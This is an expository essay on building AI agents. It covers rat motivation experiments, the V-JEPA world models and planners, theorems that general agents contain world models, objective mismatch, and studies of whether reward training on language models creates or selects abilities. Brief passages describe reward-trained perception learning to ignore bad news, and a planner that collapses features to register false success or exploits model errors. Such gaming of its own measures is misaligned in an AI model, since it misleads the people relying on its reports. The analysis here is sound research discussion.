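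As in the corridor, the prediction stayed the same while the ranking of outcomes reversed, which is strong evidence that prediction and ranking are separable. This fits Byrnes's account well, since a fixed circuit that detects the body's need for salt can act on a learned prediction of saltiness. But in earlier experiments, rats with the same sort of need often failed to perform an action they had learned would bring salt until they had tasted salt while they needed it. Robinson and Berridge think the results differed because the later experiment included a distinctive cue for the need to act on. A planner with full access to its model would not have needed such a cue.

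Brain activity in a further 21 rats also depended on the combination of salt deficiency and cue. Robinson and Berridge counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after being active. When salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever, the count in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, was 1,700 per cent above that of normal rats. The deficiency alone had a smaller effect, and in fewer regions. The exact percentages are uncertain because so few rats were spread over four conditions, but neither the need nor the cue seems to account for the response on its own.

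The need also changes the experience of the taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* says that, similarly, food tastes better to a hungry animal, water tastes better to a thirsty one, and warmth is more pleasant in the cold. The rats presumably still recognised the solution as salty after their need changed, since that is how the lever could attract them, but the disgust they had shown at the taste since the first day of training largely gave way to liking.

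## Can an agent be assembled from separately learned parts?

The salt-deprived rats and the patients with damaged basal ganglia show that knowing and wanting are separable, but the two had developed together in those brains. An engineer also needs to know whether a perception system, a world model and a source of goals can learn separately and still work when connected.

### The precedent of machine vision

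The neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubts that it can. In The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, he recalls how researchers tried to build machine vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that the visual cortex of mammals works in levels, with "simple" cells responding to edges at particular angles and "complex" cells combining information across a larger area. Computer scientists used this as a blueprint. They worked separately on finding edges, inferring shape from shading and estimating motion, and expected to join the results into a system that could see. For decades, a change in the lighting or a partly hidden object was enough to make the systems they built fail.

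Zador expects the same of agency. Neuroscientists have mapped circuits for behaviours such as fighting and mating, which can make agency look better understood than it is. He suspects that the hardest part is how competing objectives jointly produce behaviour. For example, a mouse might be eating in a pantry that smells of cat, with pups in a nest behind the wall. Hunger, fear and parental care each motivate a sensible action, but having a module for each doesn't determine how long the mouse should eat before it looks up, or how strong the smell must be before it leaves. In Zador's view, connecting modules for perceiving, planning and acting doesn't guarantee reliable purposeful behaviour.

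One weakness of the analogy is that people designed the edge detectors and shading rules by hand, while the vision systems that eventually worked learned their features from data. The history is evidence against hand-made parts, but it doesn't show what happens when the parts are learned. Zador also writes that nobody can yet trust an agent based on a language model to submit a grant proposal through a US government website. That example is dated, because such agents now routinely operate websites. But they usually follow one user's instructions, so they seldom have to balance objectives as the mouse does.

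### A robot arm trained in stages

A group at Meta that included LeCun has tried joining parts that were all learned. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a perception system on internet video, trained a world model on top of it, and then used a planner to move a robot arm. "JEPA" stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for a network that predicts features of missing data instead of the data itself.

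The perception system, or *encoder*, learned from over a million hours of video and a million still images. The training procedure removed patches from each clip. The encoder turned what remained into features, and another network used them to predict the features of the missing patches. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computed the correct features from the whole clip. Because the network predicts features rather than pixels, it can capture the path of a moving object while ignoring details it can't predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. This stage involved no actions, so the encoder could learn how cups and hands usually move, but not what a particular command to a robot would do.

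The researchers then froze the encoder, so that later training could not change it, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor had about 300 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. For each quarter of a second of video, the researchers calculated how far the gripper had moved, turned and opened or closed, and treated that change as the action. The predictor learned to compute the next frame's features from the earlier frames, the state of the gripper and the action. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards and no labels for tasks or successes.

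To use this world model, somebody has to supply a goal image, such as a photograph of the gripper in the desired place. The encoder turns the photograph into features z, and the planner searches for actions a₁, …, a_T whose predicted result P is as close to z as possible:

E = |P(a₁, …, a_T) − z|,

where the bars mean that the planner adds up the absolute differences between corresponding features. If there were only two features, the goal might be (5, 1). An action with the predicted result (3, 1) would have a distance of 2 + 0 = 2, and an action with the result (2, 2) a distance of 3 + 1 = 4, so the planner would prefer to reach (3, 1). In the robot tests, the planner drew 800 random candidates, used the best ones to draw 800 better ones, and repeated this ten times. The arm carried out one action and the planner began again from the new camera image. Choosing each action took 16 seconds.

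Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
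| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that a planner can use features that a system learned from video without being trained for a particular task. The exact percentages matter less, because each is based on 20 trials. The arm grasped the box in only 25 per cent of the grasping trials but completed the longer pick-and-place task with the same box in 65 per cent, so the results evidently depend a good deal on the details of each test.

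People supplied all the motivation in these tests. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the planner three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner pursued them in that order on a fixed schedule of four, ten and four time steps. Without the intermediate images, it would have to plan further ahead, because reaching for a cup may not make the scene look any more like the final image. Long plans are difficult for this system because its prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

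Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before the parts worked together. The predictor receives actions as movements along the robot's axes, but it has to infer from the picture where those axes point, and the robot's base was often out of view. Even with the chosen camera position, the action that the model rated best in one reaching task was in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance.

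Human goals also shaped the training data. The training needed no reward, but it drew on the behaviour of agents who already had goals, since the people who operated the arm were trying to grasp and move things. An arm that twitched at random for 62 hours would probably have produced far fewer successful grasps.

### Learning the subgoals

*FF-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that automates some of the work people did for V-JEPA 2. It learns from demonstrations which intermediate situation to aim for next, and produces each subgoal directly as features, so nobody has to supply a goal image. A search through the world model then finds actions that lead to that subgoal. In preliminary tests on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, this worked over long sequences and from random starting positions where planning without subgoals failed. The demonstrations don't need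 a record of actions, but they have to show somebody pursuing the task. The planner gets its aims by learning what others did, much as the predictor in the corridor got its preference for the right-hand end.

*H-JEPA* (2026) takes up LeCun's idea of planning at several levels. It trains a hierarchy of world models together, with the higher levels predicting further ahead. The higher levels drop details that change too fast to predict that far ahead. For example, a higher level might keep the fact that a cup is on a shelf but drop the exact angle of the gripper. Planning with the hierarchy worked better than planning at one level and needed less computation. For real robots, however, the researchers have only compared the system's plans with recordings. They have not yet let it control an arm and respond to the results. A person still specifies the final goal as a target observation.

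Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined separate and joint training in *V-JEPA Policy*. They froze a newer version of the encoder, then trained a predictor of future features together with an action network that imitates demonstrations. Both receive a written instruction. The action network uses the predictor's internal states at every layer rather than its finished prediction. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce both its own errors and the action network's, so it learns to be useful for acting as well as accurate.

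When the predictor and action network learned only from demonstrations of the tasks, the system succeeded 79.25 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the conditions between training and testing. Longer training on the same demonstrations raised this only to 81.64 per cent. Training the predictor first on a wider range of robot videos, with instructions but no record of actions, raised it to 91.50 per cent without the longer task training. On two tasks for a real two-armed robot, the same video training raised success from 45 to 80 per cent.

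Training the predictor on its own produced these large gains. However, Zhang and colleagues then trained it together with a new action network, and the two networks communicate through internal states that have no fixed meaning, so we can't expect the predictor to work if it is moved unchanged into a different agent.

### What a capable agent must know

All these systems contain world models because their designers built them in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training.

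Their proof assumes a finite world in which the agent has at least two actions, can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The chances of moving from one state to another must also stay the same over time. The original corridor doesn't meet these conditions, because a run ends at cell 1 or cell 5. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses an example that amounts to the corridor changed to meet them. A step past either end returns the agent to the middle, and any step may fail and leave the agent where it was.

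A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, each to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. The agent's *failure rate* δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

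Suppose we want to know how often a step right from cell 3 actually reaches cell 4, and can only watch the agent's choices. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step right at once, and then succeed at most 14 times in the next 25 attempts to step from cell 3 to cell 4.
- Step left at once, and then succeed more than 14 times in the next 25 attempts.

The first step doesn't count as an attempt and only shows which course the agent has chosen. If the true success rate is 60 per cent, the chance of at most 14 successes is 41 per cent and the chance of more is 59 per cent, so a perfect agent steps left. When we replace 14 with 15, the chances become 58 and 42 per cent, and the agent steps right. Because the agent switches at 15, we estimate the probability as 15/25, or 0.6. We can reconstruct the whole model from the policy by asking similar questions about every step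 from every cell.

An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If p is the true probability and n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the failure rate, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and no failures, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at depth 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts, and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at depth 201. To halve the error, the agent has to handle goals about four times as deep.

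The original proof also assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes removes this assumption, at the cost of a looser limit and the requirement that δ be below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two courses by tossing a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing. With p = 0.5 again, the guaranteed limits on the error are:

| Agent | Goal depth 51 | Goal depth 201 |
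|---|---|---|
| No failures, never acts at random | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Failure rate of 0.5, never acts at random | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| No failures, may act at random | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. Still, as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem would predict.

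The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect agent need not know any of the probabilities if it only has to produce a result at the next step. For example, if the agent must move from cell 3 to cell 4 and stepping left never works, stepping right is the best choice whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten. The agent only has to know which action is better, so an observer can't infer from its choice how likely that action is to work. The result agrees with the earlier argument that a varied enough environment forces a system to model the world, but it replaces the informal notion of variety with a measurable range of long goals.

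Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state directly, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The test goals have no time limit, so an agent can act at random until it has made all its attempts, and it needs its knowledge only for the first step. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalized for taking longer. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent could succeed without knowing anything about the underlying world.

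The theorem weakens the idea that a general agent could rely on habits alone. Richens and colleagues think it favours designs with an explicit world model, since the agent will have to learn one anyway. Silver could answer that it also favours learning from reward, since an agent that learned to achieve many goals would acquire a model without anybody adding a module for it. Neither conclusion follows from the proof, which shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. The agent may never use that information to plan, and the information may be spread throughout a network rather than stored in a separate part that could be removed.

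The proof also assumes that the agent is given its goals, and doesn't explain where they come from or why the agent should pursue them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent with a single goal, however ambitious. If an agent only ever goes to cell 5, we can tell that it prefers stepping right, but not what it would do if we wanted it to go somewhere else.

### Perception that learns to avoid bad news

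If an agent trained on reward ends up with a world model anyway, an engineer might let reward train every part, including perception. The writer Scott Alexander worries that perception trained this way may learn not to see bad news. An animal that notices a crocodile while swimming feels fear. If training treats that fear as a punishment for whatever the brain has just done, it will discourage both swimming and noticing crocodiles.

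The planner in V-JEPA 2 shows how this could happen in a machine. It measures success by the distance between two sets of features. If training could reduce that distance by adjusting the encoder, the quickest solution would be to give every image the same features. The distance would then be zero, so the planner would measure success at every goal even if the arm never moved. A purely predictive system has a similar shortcut, because identical features are also easy to predict. Assran and colleagues block it by taking the correct answers from the slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the prediction error can't adjust directly. They then freeze the encoder before the planner uses it.

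Silver and his coauthors would reply that an animal also loses reward when it mistakes a crocodile for a log. Suppose noticing a crocodile always lowers the animal's reward by 1, for the fright and the detour, and failing to notice it lowers the reward by 100 one time in ten and otherwise has no effect. Not noticing then lowers the reward by 10 on average, so an animal that correctly traces its rewards to their causes should go on noticing. But the animal is penalized every time it notices and only occasionally when it doesn't. It learns the danger of not noticing late, if at all, because it may not survive the first attack.

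The reply fails completely when the animal can't do anything about the danger. If an attack is equally likely whether or not the animal notices the crocodile, noticing it lowers the reward by 1 and brings no benefit. A perfect reward-maximiser would then learn to be blind to crocodiles. This blindness might suit its present situation, but it would serve a general agent poorly, because such an agent could later be able to escape or be asked to count crocodiles. An agent that may have to pursue new goals needs perception that is accurate about more than its current goals require.

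### Models that learn the wrong details

Training a world model only for accuracy has the opposite drawback. A learner usually trains its model to predict well and then uses it to collect reward, but reward plays no part in deciding what the model should get right, so the two objectives may not agree. Nathan Lambert and colleagues call this an *objective mismatch* in their 2020 paper, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

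*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates the problem using the example of a small model that predicts images. The model may learn the background and miss a small moving object that matters much more for control. Suppose the background covers 9,900 pixels and a ball covers 100. Learning the background would reduce the squared error by 0.01 per pixel, or 99 in total, while learning the ball would reduce it by 0.5 per pixel, or 50. If the model has room for only one, training it to minimize total error will make it learn the background, and a robot that uses the model will be unable to catch the ball.

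A planner can choose badly even when its model is very accurate. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where the model makes mistakes. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans and its model greatly overrates ten of them. The model is right about the other 99 per cent, but the plan the planner chooses, the one with the highest predicted reward, is likely to be one of the ten.

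This is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to, and that researchers still disagree about how best to train one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the objectives of model and policy as neither fully aligned nor fully separable. The problem is worse when conditions change. An agent with one task can tolerate a model that fits only the situations its usual behaviour leads to, but a change in the world may put the agent in situations the model doesn't fit.

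The proposed remedies let the agent's purposes influence its model. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on a single objective, so that improving either one raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. Their method performed about as well as earlier ones, and better on some tasks that were hard to explore. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic version of the JEPA models, describes training the features so that the distance between two situations reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. With ordinary features, a planner could rate a gripper as close to reaching a cup even if a glass screen stood between them and the gripper had to travel a long way round.

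Alexander's worry and objective mismatch concern different things, although they seem to call for opposite designs. An agent's goals can legitimately influence which features it represents and how precisely, but they should not influence whether it reports that a feature is present. For example, reward could make an animal look more closely at long brown shapes in the water, while the animal learns which ones are crocodiles from what they do next. *V-JEPA Policy* comes fairly close to this division. Errors in action affect what the predictor learns, but the predictor also has to match the features of what actually happened, and the encoder that produces those features stays frozen.

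The results so far suggest that mismatch is manageable when the encoder is large and trained on broad data. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned enough from general video to guide a gripper, although its training did not single out grippers. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of visual features within the same system, including some from models that classify or reconstruct images. Features from video prediction worked best, with the widest margin when test conditions differed from those in training. However, these tests involve short tasks with visible objects. An encoder would be much more likely to leave out a small detail that decides the outcome an hour later.

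### The part that has to command the others

It is also doubtful that LeCun's configurator could work with interchangeable parts. To adjust the other modules for each task, it must have learned what the signals inside them represent. V-JEPA 2's encoder describes an image with 1,408 unlabelled numbers at each of 256 positions. Two encoders that started from different random settings could describe screws equally well with quite different patterns of numbers. A configurator that had learned to make one of them look for screws would probably fail to do so with the other.

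Some parts are easier to exchange. Assran and colleagues used the same search method with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Choosing each action took four minutes, and the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of reaching trials but never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. The planner could work with either model because it only needs a measure of how close a predicted result is to the goal. The goal is a photograph, which each system encodes in its own features, so it doesn't have to be translated between them. Words could provide another common format, and *H-JEPA* proposes connecting the higher levels of its model to language for this purpose. Words can express conditions that a photograph can't easily show, such as "don't wake the baby", but they still have to be connected to features that distinguish a sleeping baby from a waking one.

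Separately learned parts don't have to be interchangeable. An engineer can train an encoder, freeze it and train everything else to fit it, as Assran and colleagues did with their predictor. The configurator seems the part of LeCun's design least suited to separate training, because it can't learn to direct the other modules without directing them and observing how well the whole agent performs. It is also the module that would have to balance competing objectives, such as hunger and fear in Zador's mouse.

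### An experiment that could decide the question

A fair test would compare agents that differ only in how their parts learned. Researchers could build three household robots in simulation, using networks of the same size:

- In the *staged* robot, each part learns from its own training signal, and the researchers freeze it before they train the next.
- In the *joint* robot, the same parts learn together, and success at practice tasks adjusts all of them.
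- The *transplanted* robot takes its world model from another staged robot with a different encoder, and gets only a small network to translate between the two.

All three would have to learn from the same recordings, because Keller and colleagues' comparison suggests that a robot that gathered its own data might win for that reason alone. The researchers would also test each part separately, to rule out a poor encoder or an inaccurate model as the cause if the whole robot failed.

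The robots would then receive goals that none of them had practised, and would have to divide those goals into subgoals without help. At first each robot would have one objective, such as tidying a room. Later, over several hours, it would also have to keep its battery charged, avoid breaking things and respond when somebody called. The researchers would include some losses that the robot could not prevent, and check whether it still perceived them.

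If the staged robot performed as well as the joint one throughout, Zador's pessimism about assembling modules would be wrong, at least for tasks of this kind. If it matched the joint robot with one objective but fell further behind with each one added, while every part still passed its own test, he would be right that the difficulty lies in assembling the modules. If it was already behind with one objective but caught up when the researchers enlarged the world model, that would suggest objective mismatch. If the joint robot missed losses that the staged robot noticed, Alexander's worry would be justified. If the staged robot did well but the transplanted one did not, the parts of an agent could learn separately, but only in the agent that would use them.

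## Does reward learning create new abilities or select existing ones?

V-JEPA 2 learned entirely from prediction, without reward. Language models now commonly learn to predict text first, and then a second stage of training adjusts the same network using rewards. Researchers can test what reward contributes by keeping a copy from before the second stage, the *base model*, and giving both versions the same problems. This comparison isn't possible with a squirrel, because it learns about trees and about getting fed at the same time.

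AlphaZero found openings that nobody had taught it, so reward can clearly lead to new behaviour in a board game. A language model starts from a vast stock of human text, and reward might do much less there. People who say that reward training "creates abilities" may mean any of these claims:

- It makes a behaviour common that the base model already produced occasionally.
- It teaches the model to combine skills that it could previously use only one at a time.
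- It forms a concept that the base model did not have.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew wide attention to this kind of training. The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, each with its reasoning. The program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, without grading the reasoning. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. Models trained this way often check and correct their work, which encouraged the belief that they had invented new ways to reason.

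The most common training rule compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as with the lock that had twenty switches.

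Reward may do more than select existing abilities. Rewarding success on easy problems changes the network, and the changed network may then solve harder problems that it used to fail. Only experiments can show whether this happens and how far it goes.

### Success in k attempts

A single attempt is a poor test of what a base model can do. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

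1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will almost always seem unable to solve it when tested once. In 256 attempts, however, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶).

The number of attempts allowed per problem can even change which model does better. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and reward training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The trained model does better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

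| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | Reward-trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base and reward-trained versions of several open models on mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did. In a separate training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while success within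 256 attempts fell.

A model that tries often enough might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems. In a set of simple word problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The trained model's answers were also quite probable under the base model, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. Such a network can therefore learn new patterns, and in these experiments it learned them from the stronger model.

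One objection is that whether "the base model could already do it" depends on how many attempts we allow. A language model gives some probability to nearly any text, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is a fair answer for the problems they tested, but it means an ability counts as absent only when it is too improbable to be useful, and such abilities need a separate test. One reply is ProRL (2025), which reported that prolonged reward training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

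### Making a rare behaviour common

Results from 2026 mostly support Yue's account for released models and show in more detail where the gains come from. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reward-trained models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from. These starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, a case Yue's group had largely left open. Yang also accounted for the limit on answer length. An answer cut off by the limit scores zero, however good its reasoning was up to that point.

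Suppose a base model finishes 60 of 100 answers and half of the finished ones are right, for a score of 30. After training it finishes 90, and half of those are right, for a score of 45. It has gained 15 points without reasoning any better. Under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 82 per cent of the change Yang measured came from finishing more answers in time. When the limit was raised, the base models made up most of this difference without reward training. Where the limit was already high enough, reward training mainly made the finished answers more reliable.

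After subtracting problems that only the base model could solve, those that only the trained model could solve contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang examined 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes, and only five (3.5 per cent) held up under further sampling or a reading of the answers. On physics, by Yang's main measure, the whole gain of ProRL's second version came from finishing within its limit. This shows that longer training can raise a score without widening what a model can solve, but it does not refute ProRL on the problems where it reported new successes. Yang's study is a preprint by one researcher, and it counted a problem as unsolved after only eight failures. Requiring more failures would probably leave even fewer new successes, since some of the base models would have succeeded on a later attempt.

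Reward training does more than exaggerate the base model's preferences, because reward carries information about which answer is correct. Preferences can be exaggerated without any reward, by raising the probability of each whole answer to some power and rescaling. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and a right one 0.4, using the fourth power changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, which makes the wrong answer more likely. Reward would instead raise the probability of the right answer.

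Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this sharpening on a base model with 4 billion parameters. It helped a little on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. Reward training nearly doubled the model's first-attempt success rate on 120 AIME problems, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

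The researchers then looked for the words that made the difference. They let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. The choices differed at about 4 per cent of positions.

| How the answers were produced | Success at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
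| Base model with the trained model's choices inserted | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

A single opening word recovered 35 per cent of the gain, presumably because it leads into a style of writing in which the model works more carefully. The inserted choices recovered about 90 per cent. The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution if something else steered it at a few points, so reward training had taught it when to do things that it mostly knew how to do. Those points still matter, because each inserted token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. Inserting the base model's own first choice at the same places helped much less.

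The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. It solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. So a higher score doesn't have to come with the loss of breadth that Yue's group observed, although avoiding that loss this way takes a lot of computation, because two models must run at every step.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed selection in small models that they had taught specific methods for solving arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backward. One model learned from examples that worked forward, another from examples that worked backward,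 and a third from a mixture in which methods were matched to problems at random. All three then received reward training on longer problems.

| Method in the examples | Correct before reward training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third model quickly learned which method suited which problem. The backward model rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the problems that suit its method and did not improve on the others. None of the models developed the method it lacked. Reward therefore selected methods and made them more dependable, but only methods the examples had provided.

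These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on short problems with one correct answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result might gather experience that its base model could never have generated, a possibility their results do not rule out.

### Combining known skills

Reward can have a larger effect when a task needs several skills in a row, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training raises the success rate at each step to 70 per cent, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so steady improvement at each step can look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

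They tested this with invented algebras, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. Reward training used only single operations, and the test problems chained two to five of them. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 per cent became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. The researchers count this as a new ability. But by the formula above, a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success would fail 128 times in a row in 73 per cent of cases, and would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts in 92 per cent. The base models may therefore have already been able to solve some of these problems, though very rarely. Even so, the higher success rate makes a large practical difference to a user.

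The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had previously mastered, because maximising the average reward can improve one skill while weakening another.

In other experiments, practice on single skills was not enough. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, defined a skill as predicting what a given function does to a string of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter. A model that has learned both can turn "cab" into "bac" and "bac" into "bbac", but might still fail when asked for g(f("cab")). Their model first learned the individual functions by predicting text, then went through reward training. The researchers had made up the functions, so the model's earlier data could not have contained the combinations.

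Yuan and colleagues report that when the model was rewarded only for single functions, it excelled at those but failed to combine them. When it was rewarded for simple combinations, it learned to combine functions in ways it had not practised and to handle chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by predicting the next token produced none of these effects, so the data alone could not explain them. Yuan and colleagues also argue that Yue's conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts, because such tasks leave little to discover.

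Several other studies also find that practice at combining skills carries over to harder combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026), the closest of these to ordinary mathematics, joined existing problems in pairs so that the second required the answer to the first, and trained models on the pairs. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69.4 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after reward training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combination.

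The structure of the combination matters as well as its length. In the number game Countdown, a player has to reach a target using given numbers. Both (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) and 2 × (3 + (10 − 1)) make 24, but the first splits into two equal halves, while the second nests one operation inside another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that reward-trained models generalised to solution shapes they had not seen. The models mastered shallow, balanced shapes before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, like the second example.

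In an experiment by Krishnamurthy's group, a model could solve single problems but had never seen an example of two joined together. Rewarding it for solving chains of three to five brought no improvement. When the examples it saw before reward training included chains of two, the same rewards extended its skill to the longer chains. The group acknowledges that its result is in tension with Yuan's finding.

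The results may differ because some models sometimes succeeded at a combination when reward training began and others never did. Wang's models probably knew how to work through an expression in order and failed mainly through slips, so more accurate steps were enough. Yuan's model must have sometimes combined two functions correctly, or the rewards would have had nothing to strengthen. Krishnamurthy's model may never have succeeded with chains of three or more, so every answer in a group would have scored zero. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the initial success rate on one task while keeping everything else the same.

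### New steps made from old ones

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that reward can build an ability the base model did not have in practice. The researchers trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. Its data consisted of strings that changed one step at a time according to fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the string "bae" can become "bc" and then "a".

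In the reward stage, the network had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. It received a reward of 1 for a well-formed answer that ended in the right letter and 0 otherwise. The researchers limited answer length and made problems harder by choosing strings for which the ordinary steps would not fit within that limit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the network could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, though it had practised only on the three easier levels.

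The network did this by inventing valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. Training first strengthened the ordinary steps. The shortcuts became common later, and the network then reused the same ones in many problems. The easier problems were probably essential, because the network could solve them before it could solve the hard ones.

The researchers also trained a copy to imitate its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first and then stopped improving, although it also tried many shortcuts, most of them invalid. To see why the two methods differ, suppose four answers in a group of eight succeed, and the same invalid step appears in two of the successes and all four failures. Imitation copies everything in the successful answers, including the invalid step. The reward rule gives each success +1 and each failure −1, so the step's total is 2 − 4 = −2 and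 the step becomes less common. Failed attempts are therefore useful, as long as some attempts at the same problem succeed.

Shortcuts emerged reliably only if the base model's training data contained runs of several reductions in a row. The same proportion of reductions scattered among other steps did not reliably produce them. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reward training builds procedures from ingredients the base model provides, which is more than selecting existing abilities but less than inventing them from nothing.

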